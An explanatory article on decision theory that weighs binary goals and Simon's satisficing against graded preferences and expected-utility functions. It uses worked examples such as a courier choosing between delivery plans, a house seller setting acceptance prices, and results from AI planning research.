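# Binary Goals, Graded Preferences and the Case for Utility Functions

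## What goals, preferences and utility functions are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person, though artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also apply the word to computer programs. Two common ways to represent what an agent wants are goals and utility functions. A goal is a condition that each outcome either satisfies or fails. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether goals are enough for a rational agent or whether rational choice requires the finer structure of a utility function.

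A courier must deliver a parcel by noon and has two plans. Under Plan A, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.90 and otherwise arrives one hour late. Under Plan B, it arrives on time with probability 0.95 and is otherwise lost.

| | On time | One hour late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

The courier must choose a plan before knowing how it will turn out. The case does not specify how much an hour's delay matters or what the parcel is worth.

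### Outcomes and goals

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about and might affect. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, the computer scientists Wellman and Doyle (1991) allow an outcome to be either the state of the world when a plan ends or the whole history of states along the way. If outcomes are only final states, a parcel arriving at noon is the same outcome whether the drive was reckless or careful. For the courier, three outcomes are enough: on time, one hour late, and lost.

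Mathematically, a goal is the subset of all outcomes in which a given condition holds. The courier's goal contains only "on time", so "one hour late" and "lost" count equally as failures. In classical AI planning, where a program searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal state, every plan that reaches the goal counts as equally good. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996 to see how common this convention was. Of the 67 papers that reported actual algorithms and made their definition of success clear, 55 used the all-or-nothing definition.

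*Preference*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes achievement goals, which must hold in some final state, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way. A robot might have the achievement goal of bringing Sam a cup of coffee and the maintenance goal of not hurting anyone. A maintenance goal is still binary, but whether it is met depends on the whole history of states, so outcomes have to be defined as histories.

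Wellman and Doyle point out that adopting a goal involves both finding a state desirable and committing to pursue it. A person can think it desirable to speak Finnish without intending to learn it. Whether goals can replace a utility function depends mainly on desirability, which is why Wellman and Doyle set commitment aside.

### Preference orders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* characterises preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in which an agent ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one thing at a time. Accounts of preference usually start with a single relation, "at least as good as, for this agent", which logicians write as ≽. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. An agent is indifferent between X and Y when both hold, meaning that the agent considers them equally good. A preference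 order is a ranking of outcomes by ≽.

Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. They are transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z.

Completeness rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Her preferences are then incomplete, which is different from being indifferent, because she hasn't judged the two losses equally bad either. Sometimes more thought or information would fill the gap, but in other cases the agent may have no way to weigh the advantages and disadvantages against each other. How demanding completeness is depends a good deal on the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts investment portfolios, which an agent can plausibly rank, with a choice between making two more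 people literate and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty.

It also depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, an approach called revealed preference. This makes preferences automatically complete, since an agent who faces two options always ends up doing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. An agent can then pick one of two options without having ranked them, so whether rationality requires a ranking is a substantive question.

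Transitivity is harder to accept when the differences between options are very small. Suppose a drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. If she cannot taste a single grain, she may be indifferent between every cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Her indifference is then not transitive, and so neither are her preferences. The example is good evidence that people can have such preferences, but it does not settle whether a rational agent may have them.

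A goal can be read as everything an agent wants. On that reading, it gives a preference order with only two ranks. The agent prefers any outcome that meets the goal to any that doesn't, and is indifferent between outcomes of the same rank. This order is complete and transitive. Wellman and Doyle think this reading fits few real goals. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey also has reason to care how long it takes to get them, how good they are, and whether it slips on a peel on the way, so some outcomes with bananas are worse for it than some without.

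One proposal is that a goal expresses a preference "all else being equal". For example, if the goal is to have bananas, then having them is at least as good as not having them when the two outcomes are otherwise alike. Logicians and computer scientists regularly study comparisons of this kind (*Preference Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). On this reading, a set of goals ranks some pairs of outcomes but leaves many others unranked, including pairs in which each outcome meets a goal that the other doesn't.

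### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists once took utility to be pleasure and held that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked this view, Pareto because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. The modern theory instead starts with an agent's preferences and uses a utility function to represent them numerically. A function u represents a preference order if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. So it is a mistake to explain a preference for Cardiff over Bangkok by Cardiff's higher utility, unless one has an independent account of what utility measures.

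Suppose that a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam (the destinations come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory). The numbers 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff represent this order, as do 0, 1 and 100 or 0, 99 and 100. If only the order of the numbers has meaning, the utility is ordinal, and the large gap between 1 and 100 carries no information about the traveller. When the set of outcomes is finite, an ordinal utility function can represent preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive.

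Ordinal preferences are enough to determine a trade-off rate, which is how much of one good an agent would give up for a little more of another. If Sam is indifferent between a plain coffee now and a slightly better one in two minutes, then two minutes is the longest Sam would wait for that improvement. The rate follows from Sam's indifference between two sure things, and every utility function that represents the same order yields the same rate. The textbook on computational agents nonetheless lists trade-offs between waiting time and type of drink under cardinal preference.

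Chance changes this. A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that yields various outcomes with given probabilities, so both of the courier's plans are lotteries. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

For Plan A, this is 0.90 times the utility of delivery on time plus 0.10 times the utility of delivery an hour late. Ordinal utilities cannot be used in this calculation, because they record only the order of outcomes. Suppose one lottery gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first lottery has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If we replace the 5 with a 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, so the new numbers represent the agent's ordinal preferences equally well, but the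 second lottery now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

Averaging makes sense only with cardinal utility, in which ratios of differences also have meaning. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure it. In the traveller's case, Amsterdam, the worst destination, gets utility 0 and Cardiff, the best, gets utility 1. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If the traveller is indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the expected utility of the lottery is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, so Bangkok also gets utility 0.75. A traveller who thought Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam would give up Bangkok for a much smaller chance of Cardiff.

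The two end points were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4. On both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and that ratio is a fact about the traveller's preferences. Temperature works the same way. The difference between 41 °C and 43 °C equals the difference between 27 °C and 29 °C, and the two differences are also equal in Fahrenheit. Ratios of the utilities themselves mean nothing, because they change with the scale. Cardiff's utility is a third larger than Bangkok's on the first scale and a quarter larger on the second. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 0.75 even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three cities.

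The procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this assumption with conditions, called axioms, on preferences between lotteries. Much of the later dispute is about whether a rational agent must meet these axioms.

If a single goal is taken to be everything an agent wants, it has a utility function too. Any function works if it gives one number to all the outcomes that meet the goal and a lower number to all the others. Defenders of goals and defenders of utility functions can therefore agree that numbers may be used. They disagree about whether two levels are enough and, if not, whether all the levels must lie on one scale.

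### Three claims about utility

People who say that rational agents "have" a utility function may mean that an agent ought to choose the option with the highest expected utility, that a utility function can describe the agent's choices, or that the agent calculates with one. These claims are largely independent. A utility function can describe the choices of a shopper who always takes the cheaper of two identical tins, even though the shopper compares only prices. A program can score each option, pick the highest, and still choose inconsistently because its scoring rule changes between decisions. A claim about how agents ought to choose may be true of agents who often fail to choose that way.

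In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes normative uses of the theory from interpretive and descriptive ones. Interpretive theorists assume that a person is roughly rational and infer her beliefs and desires from her preferences. Descriptive theorists, mostly psychologists and economists, want to predict what people do, and many have abandoned expected utility because people depart from it in regular ways. Buchak also distinguishes the view that utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Even the first view doesn't require people to calculate utilities. In Buchak's own account, a person who acts aims to take the means to her ends, and she can do this without consciously maximising anything.

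The claim that an agent ought to maximise expected utility has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, the agent already has a utility function and ought to maximise its expectation. In the weaker form, the agent's preferences need only be coherent, in the sense that they maximise the expectation of some utility function. An agent can meet this requirement without having any numbers in mind. Anyone who thinks that utility merely represents preferences can accept only the weaker form, because on that view there is no utility prior to the preferences for the agent to maximise.

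Description raises a different difficulty, which is how closely the preferences we attribute to someone must fit their behaviour. Buchak imagines someone who generally takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 per cent, but who once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. An interpreter who demanded a perfect fit could not attribute coherent preferences to this person. Buchak would look for the nearest coherent set of preferences and treat the exception as a lapse.

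A utility function can also be too easy to fit. Maurice, a character Buchak borrows from the philosopher John Broome, prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him, and he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. No utility function can represent a circle of strict preferences. But if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, the circle disappears. An interpreter who may always divide outcomes this finely can fit a utility function to any choices, so it is uninformative to claim that one describes them. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Other philosophers distinguish outcomes by what the agent cares about.

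Some theorists hold that goals are enough for rational choice, at least when an agent can set a threshold for a satisfactory outcome. Others hold that an agent who must weigh risks and competing aims needs a utility function. Still others accept that preferences come in degrees but deny that they must all fit on one scale.

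## The view that goals and satisfactory levels are enough

On this view, a rational agent needs only to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and then find an action that leads to a satisfactory one. The American social scientist Herbert Simon worked out the classic version in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists and philosophers now call the method satisficing. A satisficing agent takes the first option it finds that reaches its aspiration level, the lowest level it counts as satisfactory, without looking for the best. Satisficing has the same structure as pursuing a goal, because each outcome either reaches the aspiration level or doesn't.

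### Simon's model of choice

Simon began with the standard theory's assumptions about a person making a choice. She can describe every possible outcome of every action. She can rank all the outcomes and attach a definite payoff to each. Unless she plans only for the worst case, she also knows either which outcome each action will bring or how probable each outcome is.

Simon saw no evidence that people can do all this in situations of any complexity, or that they do. He had little systematic evidence of his own and relied on introspection and what he called "casual empiricism". His objection also applies only to the claim that people calculate with utilities, not to the claim that a utility function can describe their choices.

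Simon's main simplification was to give each outcome a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, or, in a game, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agent then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which requires no probabilities. If only delivery by noon is satisfactory, the rule selects neither of the courier's two plans, because neither guarantees it. If an hour's delay is also satisfactory, the rule selects Plan A, because Plan B might lose the parcel. It would do so even if the chance of loss were one in a million.

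The only evaluation left is sorting the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a 2004 collection of essays, the philosopher Michael Byron imagines a bettor who can keep $10, stake it on a horse at odds of 4 to 1, or stake it on a long shot at 24 to 1. The bettor would be satisfied to win more than $100, or to lose the $10, since he would at least have had a chance. He would not be satisfied to keep the money or win a smaller sum. Only the bet on the long shot passes Simon's test. The bettor needs no arithmetic to reach this answer, but it is only as sensible as his sorting of the outcomes.

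Two-valued payoffs also make it easier to search for an action. Simon's procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a rough idea of which outcomes each action could lead to.
2. Pick out some outcomes that are satisfactory.
3. Gather information only about which actions could lead to those outcomes.
4. Look for an action whose possible outcomes are all among them.

Once the search succeeds, more information cannot improve the choice, because no outcome has a payoff above 1. The agent therefore doesn't have to estimate whether more information would be worth gathering.

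Simon thought that chess players often choose moves this way. White picks a move that leads to a clearly won position if Black answers in a certain way, then checks Black's other replies. If one of them lets Black escape, White drops the move and tries another. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

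This was a rough estimate from only two positions. Simon noted that the saving depends on a good share of the winning positions in chess being easy to recognise as won. He allowed that in the opening a player might do better to score positions on a continuous scale. Chess also suits the model because a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so three values describe the result fully, whereas they would leave out differences between amounts of money.

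### The house sale

In another of Simon's examples, a man selling his house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the obvious objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. A function that gives both prices the value 1 therefore seems to misrepresent what the seller wants.

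Simon had two replies. The first is that the seller may never face a choice between the two prices. Offers often arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Each day he needs only an acceptance price, which divides offers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This is a good account of the daily decision, but it does not show that the seller's preferences have only two levels. Simon did not think they had only two, since his seller takes the highest offer if several acceptable ones arrive together.

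The other reply is that a two-valued function can approximate a finer one. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility curve rises steeply and then flattens, and a single step from 0 to 1 may be close enough. The approximation works well if the curve is nearly flat above the acceptance price, but not for a seller to whom another $9,000 would make a real difference. We need at least a rough idea of the finer function to know how good the approximation is.

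Neither reply explains where the acceptance price comes from, which Simon addressed in an appendix. His seller sets a price each day and takes the highest offer above it, or keeps the house until the next day if there is none. If the seller knows the probability of each offer on each day, he can set the prices that maximise the expected sale price. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the sale price the seller can expect if he waits and sets his later prices optimally.

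The seller can find these prices by working backward from the last day. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $16,000 or $25,000, and must sell by the third day. On the third day he has to take whatever he is offered, which is $20,500 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. He therefore starts the second day with an even chance of selling for $25,000 or going on to a third day worth $20,500. The average of these is $22,750, which is his acceptance price on the first day.

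| Day | Acceptance price | Expected sale price at the start of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,750 | $23,875 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $22,750 |
| 3 | Any offer | $20,500 |

A seller who kept to an acceptance price of $15,000 would take the first offer, whatever it was. He would get $20,500 on average, which is $3,375 less.

The appendix derives the threshold from a graded payoff. The seller averages amounts of money, weighted by their probabilities, which he could not do if he treated all satisfactory prices alike. He can sort offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory only after this calculation.

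Simon pointed out that the calculation requires nearly complete information about the probabilities of future offers, which few sellers have, so he described a rougher method. The seller assumes there is some price at which he could certainly sell in the end, starts with a high acceptance price, and adjusts it as he watches the offers until he accepts one. This method does not need probability calculations or cardinal utility. It does need a ranking of prices, because the seller would have no reason to start high if he did not prefer a higher price.

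### How aspiration levels change

Simon expected an agent's aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. If many options are satisfactory, raising the level narrows them down, and if none is, lowering it eventually makes one satisfactory. Giarlotta and Petralia give the example of a seller who lowers her price after a run of low bids (*Simon's bounded rationality*, 2024).

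An agent who finds no satisfactory option can also look for new ones, and Simon described agents who rely more on this search as more persistent. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probabilities. They were reluctant to choose only from the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

House buyers adjust their standards in much the same way. In an example from the philosopher David Schmidtz's *Rationality within Reason* (1992), a buyer finds a satisfactory house within five minutes, decides that his expectations were too pessimistic, and resumes the search with a higher aspiration level. To do this, he must know which houses would be better than the one he has found. A goal with only two classes of outcome doesn't contain that information, so he can't use it to set the new level.

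Schmidtz also describes how the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 per cent, and he bought it. He applied a binary decision rule to a score that came in degrees.

Simon wrote that if we could measure both the payoffs and the costs of search, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, or how long an agent should search before lowering its standards. His central claim was that agents usually don't know these costs. He accepted, however, that judging which of two decision procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both. His theory therefore leaves room for a graded standard in evaluating procedures, even if the agents who follow them never use it.

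### Goals in automated planning

Haddawy and Hanks list three practical reasons for designers of planning programs to prefer goals to utility functions. A goal is easier to state, it shows which actions are relevant, and it limits how far ahead the program has to plan.

The most important advantage of goals is probably that they help a program find relevant actions. Suppose the goal is that a parcel be at an office by noon. The program looks for actions that would put the parcel there and finds "drive the van from the depot to the office". The parcel must be in the van first, so the program next looks for actions that load it. Working backward lets the program skip irrelevant actions, such as repainting the van. If it had only a function that compared the outcomes of finished plans, it would have to construct two complete plans, work out all the possible results of each, discard the worse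 plan and start again. The comparison would not show how to improve a plan or whether a half-built plan was any good.

These advantages help explain why most of the 1990s planning papers that Haddawy and Hanks counted defined success as reaching the goal. Of the 12 that did not, 8 used a model that Haddawy and Hanks favour, which gives credit for partly achieving a goal and accounts for the resources a plan uses. The count records what researchers found workable at the time.

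The model in those 8 papers is important for the wider dispute, because it combines an explicit goal with graded payoffs. The program can use the goal to find promising plans and the payoffs to choose between them. So although goals are very useful for search, this does not show that they are enough for evaluation. (Haddawy and Hanks also proved that maximising the chance of reaching a goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has just two levels.)

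In his 1978 Nobel lecture, quoted in Athenarium's blog post *Rationality, search, and satisfaction*, Simon wrote that decision makers can find either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought that neither approach was better in general, so an agent with limited time could keep a utility function and simplify its picture of the world rather than settle for a satisfactory solution.

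### Is satisficing rational in itself?

The satisficing described so far is a way for agents to cope with limited time and information. The philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), arguing that a rational person may knowingly turn down a better option for one that is good enough, even when the better one would take no extra time, effort or money. Simon did not go this far. Slote quotes him as holding that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about.

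Slote relied mostly on examples. An office worker who is neither hungry nor full has a refrigerator of free snacks beside her desk. She would enjoy one, and she isn't dieting or worried about spoiling her dinner, but she declines because she is fine as she is. In a fairy tale, someone with a single wish asks for enough money to live comfortably, knowing that he would be better off with more. Slote also changed the house sale so that the seller loses nothing by waiting. The seller has a firm offer from a buyer who doesn't expect an answer for several days, and a better offer might arrive in the meantime. The seller accepts at once because the price is good enough.

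A common reply is that people who settle for a good enough option are really optimising. As Byron explains the argument, whatever makes an option good enough can be included in the agent's utility, which makes the chosen option the best one. Slote answered that, by the same reasoning, a person who dies for others would be pursuing his own good because he preferred to die, even though what someone prefers may not benefit him.

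Slote is right about this, but his answer concerns well-being, whereas a utility function represents preferences. If someone consistently prefers moderate wealth to great wealth, a utility function can represent this by giving moderate wealth the higher number. Slote held that a moderate person can regard taking less as the best thing to do, even though it isn't the best result for her. His examples therefore count against the view that rational people always maximise their own good, but they do not show that rational people lack utility functions.

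The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Slote's moderate person has a reason to choose moderate wealth, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote replied that we can rationally pick one of two equally good options without a reason to prefer it. This is true, but in his own examples the options are not equally good for the person. His better reply was that a moderate person can count "much more than I need" as a reason against great wealth.

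Schmidtz pressed the objection with a simpler case. A seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so the fact that $200,000 is satisfactory cannot be a reason to choose it over $210,000. Slote had already conceded much of this in a footnote, where he denied that a moderate seller should turn down a firm $90,000 for a firm $80,000. He objected only to holding out for more, which he thought could be a kind of "grubbing". The house sale therefore supports the claim that it can be rational to stop searching, but gives little support to refusing a better offer that has already been made.

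Schmidtz concluded that satisficing is rational only as a means. Someone who wants her life as a whole to go well has many aims, and looking for the best possible toothpaste would leave her less time for the others. She could try to work out exactly when further search stops being worthwhile, but that is also a search, and it may require information that is not worth gathering. At some point she has to stop because she has found something good enough. This is a strong argument that even a committed optimiser must satisfice somewhere. But her reason for satisficing is still a further aim, that her life go as well as possible, and that aim comes in degrees.

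Schmidtz borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock that does not depend on limited time or information. An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day. If he always takes the better option, he never drinks it. It is sensible for him to pick a date, even though the next day would always be better. A utility function can represent his preferences by assigning a higher number to each later date, but because there is no highest number, he cannot choose a date by maximising.

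Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that the two sides have often talked past each other. Many defences of satisficing describe someone who takes less because of a competing consideration, such as a duty to her family or respect for another person's rights. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for taking less simply because enough is all one wants. He finds no good argument that this is rational, but thinks the main objections also fail. Critics usually assume that a rational agent must choose the better option unless something counts against it, which is what defenders of satisficing deny.

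In its place, Tucker proposes that the advantages of a better option require the agent to take it only if the alternative falls below the threshold for being good enough. Otherwise, they permit the agent to take it but do not require it. A person choosing between 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being could then rationally take either. The proposal is coherent, so the critics need to argue for their assumption. However, it does not reduce preferences to two levels, because the agent must still rank outcomes that fall short of the threshold. For example, a courier who can no longer deliver on time would have to choose a late delivery over a lost parcel.

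## The view that goals leave out what a trade-off needs

A goal divides outcomes into two classes but does not rank the outcomes within either class. It therefore gives an agent no reason to choose between two plans that would both achieve it, or to prefer a near miss to a disaster when every available plan falls short. Wellman and Doyle concluded that goals cannot be the only basis for rational action, because agents in realistic situations face uncertain results and can often achieve part of what they want.

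Their hungry monkey can run into both problems. Suppose it could reach ripe bananas in a minute or rotten ones in an hour. Both plans achieve its goal of having bananas, so judged by that goal alone, spending an hour to get the rotten ones is just as good. If all the bananas are out of reach, the goal gives the monkey no reason to stay on the ground rather than make a hopeless jump and break a leg.

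In *Planning and decision theory*, Haddawy and Rendell (1990) had already listed this all-or-nothing test as one of nine limitations of the planning programs of the time. The programs could not represent an aim such as getting to Tucson on as little fuel as possible. They also could not take advantage of an unexpected opportunity, such as a car for sale at an excellent price. An agent with a single goal and no other preferences can count a situation as an opportunity only if it helps achieve that goal.

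The natural fix is to give the monkey more goals, such as getting the bananas quickly and staying uninjured. Whether this helps depends on what it means to have several goals at once.

### Several goals at once

On the simplest reading of a goal, any outcome that meets it is at least as good as any outcome that doesn't. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that this reading allows at most three levels of success, however many independent goals the agent has. An outcome can meet all the goals, some of them or none, and all outcomes that meet some but not all are equally good.

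*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives the example of a job seeker who wants high pay and short hours. If any outcome that meets a goal is at least as good as any outcome that fails it, then a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, because it meets the pay goal. But the badly paid job is also at least as good as the well-paid one, because it meets the hours goal. The job seeker must therefore be indifferent between them. With ten goals, an outcome that met nine would be no better than an outcome that met one. Doyle and colleagues called their theorem "No tradeoffs" because adding goals on this reading rules out trade-offs.

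Wellman and Doyle avoid this result by comparing outcomes only when all else is equal. They split the description of an outcome into two parts, whether a condition G holds and everything else, which we can call w. Then G is a goal if

(G, w) ≽ (not G, w)

for every w that is possible both with G and without it. It is a strict goal if the agent also strictly prefers having G for at least one w. On this definition, the monkey's goal has no implications for whether bananas are worth a broken leg.

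Under this definition, whether something is a goal can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine a person who cares about three facts: whether she is wearing a raincoat, whether she is out in the rain, and whether her dog has fleas. She prefers to wear the raincoat when she is out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. If we describe outcomes by these three facts, neither wearing the raincoat nor not wearing it is a goal, because each is better in one case and worse in the other.

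Now suppose we replace the fact about rain with two others: "she is wearing a raincoat and is not out in the rain" and "she is not wearing a raincoat and is not out in the rain". When she is out of the rain, putting on the raincoat changes both facts, so all else is not equal and the comparison no longer counts. The only comparisons left are those in the rain, where she prefers the raincoat. Wearing it has become a goal, although her preferences have not changed.

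Wellman and Doyle suggest avoiding the problem by using a more fundamental goal, such as being dry, or by limiting the goal to occasions when she is out in the rain. Both are sensible, but to choose between them we have to know when and why she wants the raincoat. On this account, goals summarise preferences but cannot replace them.

Planning programs often split the goal of having two things into two separate goals, one for each thing. Doyle and colleagues show that this step isn't always valid. For example, a hiker might most want to carry both a tent and its poles, but prefer carrying neither to carrying only one. Having both is a goal for her, but having the tent is not, because without the poles it is just extra weight. A program that treated the tent as a separate goal might pack it even when the poles were missing.

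### What a set of goals leaves unranked

A set of all-else-equal goals ranks one outcome at least as high as another if the first meets every goal that the second meets and everything not covered by the goals is the same. This gives only a partial order, a ranking with gaps. For the job seeker, a well-paid job with short hours comes first and a badly paid job with long hours comes last, but the goals do not rank the two jobs in between against each other. She is free to prefer either, which is better than forced indifference, but her goals don't determine which she should take.

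More careful reasoning from the same goals cannot fill this gap. Doyle and colleagues proved that when a set of goals leaves two outcomes unranked, the goals are consistent with one preference order that ranks the first outcome higher and another that ranks the second higher. Two people with the same goals could therefore rationally choose different jobs.

The share of pairs that goals leave unranked grows quickly with the number of goals. Two goals can be met or missed in four combinations, which form six pairs, and the goals rank all but one. Ten goals give 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs. Even if everything else is equal, the goals rank only about 11 per cent of those pairs.

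To make a trade-off, Wellman and Doyle say, we need to know how strongly the agent prefers each of the competing goals and how the goals interact. *Agent Design Space*, another section of the artint.info textbook on computational agents, gives the example of a doctor who must consider a patient's suffering, life expectancy and quality of life, and costs to the patient and to society. These considerations often conflict, and the doctor cannot tell from a list of them how much extra suffering a longer life is worth.

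### Ranking plans by their chance of success

Defenders of goals can rank plans by their probability of achieving the goal, without ranking the outcomes that achieve it or the outcomes that don't. Wellman and Doyle accept that a chess program can evaluate a position by the probability of winning from it. A goal with only two classes of outcome then produces a ranking of plans with as many levels as there are different probabilities of success.

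Haddawy and Hanks found that a higher chance of reaching the goal guarantees a higher expected utility only if the utility function has exactly two values, a high one for every outcome that meets the goal and a low one for every outcome that doesn't.

It is easy to see that two values are enough. If the high value is H and the low value is L, the expected utility of a plan is

EU = L + (H − L) × (probability of reaching the goal),

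which rises whenever the probability does.

To prove that nothing else will do, suppose that outcomes g1 and g2 both meet the goal but g1 has the higher utility, and that outcome b fails the goal. Compare two plans, where p is a probability between 0 and 1 and e is a small positive number:

- Plan 1 leads to g1 with probability p and otherwise to b.
- Plan 2 leads to g2 with probability p + e and otherwise to b.

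Plan 2 is more likely to reach the goal. The difference in expected utility is

EU(Plan 1) − EU(Plan 2) = p[u(g1) − u(g2)] − e[u(g2) − u(b)].

The first term is positive and does not depend on e, while the second approaches zero as e does. So if e is small enough, Plan 1 has the higher expected utility despite its lower chance of success. For example, let g1 be a parcel that arrives intact, with utility 10, g2 a parcel that arrives dented, with utility 8, and b a lost parcel, with utility 0. An intact delivery with probability 0.5 has an expected utility of 5, while a dented delivery with probability 0.6 has an expected utility of 4.8.

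The same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose that b1 and b2 both fail the goal and b1 has the higher utility. One plan leads to a successful outcome g with probability p and otherwise to b1. A second plan leads to g with probability p + e and otherwise to b2. The first plan's advantage in expected utility is

(1 − p)[u(b1) − u(b2)] − e[u(g) − u(b2)],

which is again positive when e is small enough. The two rankings can therefore agree on all plans only if all successes have the same utility and all failures have the same utility.

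The theorem covers every conceivable plan, so the two rankings may still agree for an agent with only a few plans to choose from, even if her utility function has many levels. The theorem also takes expected utility as the standard of comparison, so it cannot show that someone who maximises her chance of success is irrational. It does show that if such a person also maximises expected utility across all plans, she must be indifferent to everything except whether she reaches the goal. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because few people are indifferent in this way about what they pursue.

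### The courier's choice

The courier's two plans illustrate the second half of the proof, since they differ in how they fail. Let delivery on time have utility 1 and a lost parcel utility 0, and let v be the utility of delivery an hour late. Then

EU(Plan A) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × v = 0.90 + 0.10v

EU(Plan B) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

Plan A is better exactly when 0.90 + 0.10v is greater than 0.95, which means when v is greater than 0.5.

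We can reach the same answer by looking at where the plans differ. Both include a 90 per cent chance of delivery on time. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the parcel is certain to be late under Plan A, while under Plan B it is equally likely to arrive on time or be lost. The courier should choose Plan A if a certain delay is better than that even chance. If the parcel is a cake for a party that ends at half past twelve, late delivery is little better than none, so Plan B is better. If it is a passport for a traveller who flies in the evening, an hour's delay hardly matters, so Plan A is better.

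A courier who only maximises the chance of delivery by noon chooses Plan B for both the cake and the passport, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. This comparison does not involve v. Changing the goal to "delivered by one o'clock" reverses the choice, since Plan A is certain to meet that goal and Plan B is not, but the comparison still does not involve v. The first goal treats a late delivery as worthless, and the second treats it as being as good as one on time.

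The courier could get the right answer by using the first goal for cakes and the second for passports. This is Simon's idea that a two-valued function can approximate a finer one. But to choose the right goal, the courier must already know whether v is above or below 0.5.

The right goal also changes with the probabilities. Suppose v is 0.6. Plan A then has an expected utility of 0.96, so it is better than Plan B, and the goal "delivered by one o'clock" gives the right answer. If a safer road reduced Plan B's chance of loss from 5 to 3 per cent, its expected utility would be 0.97 and it would be the better plan. The courier would then have to switch to the goal "delivered by noon", although the value of a late delivery had not changed.

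### Four things a bare goal omits

Haddawy and Hanks list four things that a goal about the final state leaves out: timing, trade-offs among goals, partial satisfaction, and incidental costs and benefits. The list is a good guide to what planners need, but not every item on it requires graded preferences.

Timing often doesn't require graded preferences. If outcomes are whole histories, a strict deadline is binary, like a maintenance goal, because each history either meets it or doesn't. Graded preferences matter only when a deadline is soft, as when finishing at 12:05 is better than finishing the next morning, even though both miss a noon deadline.

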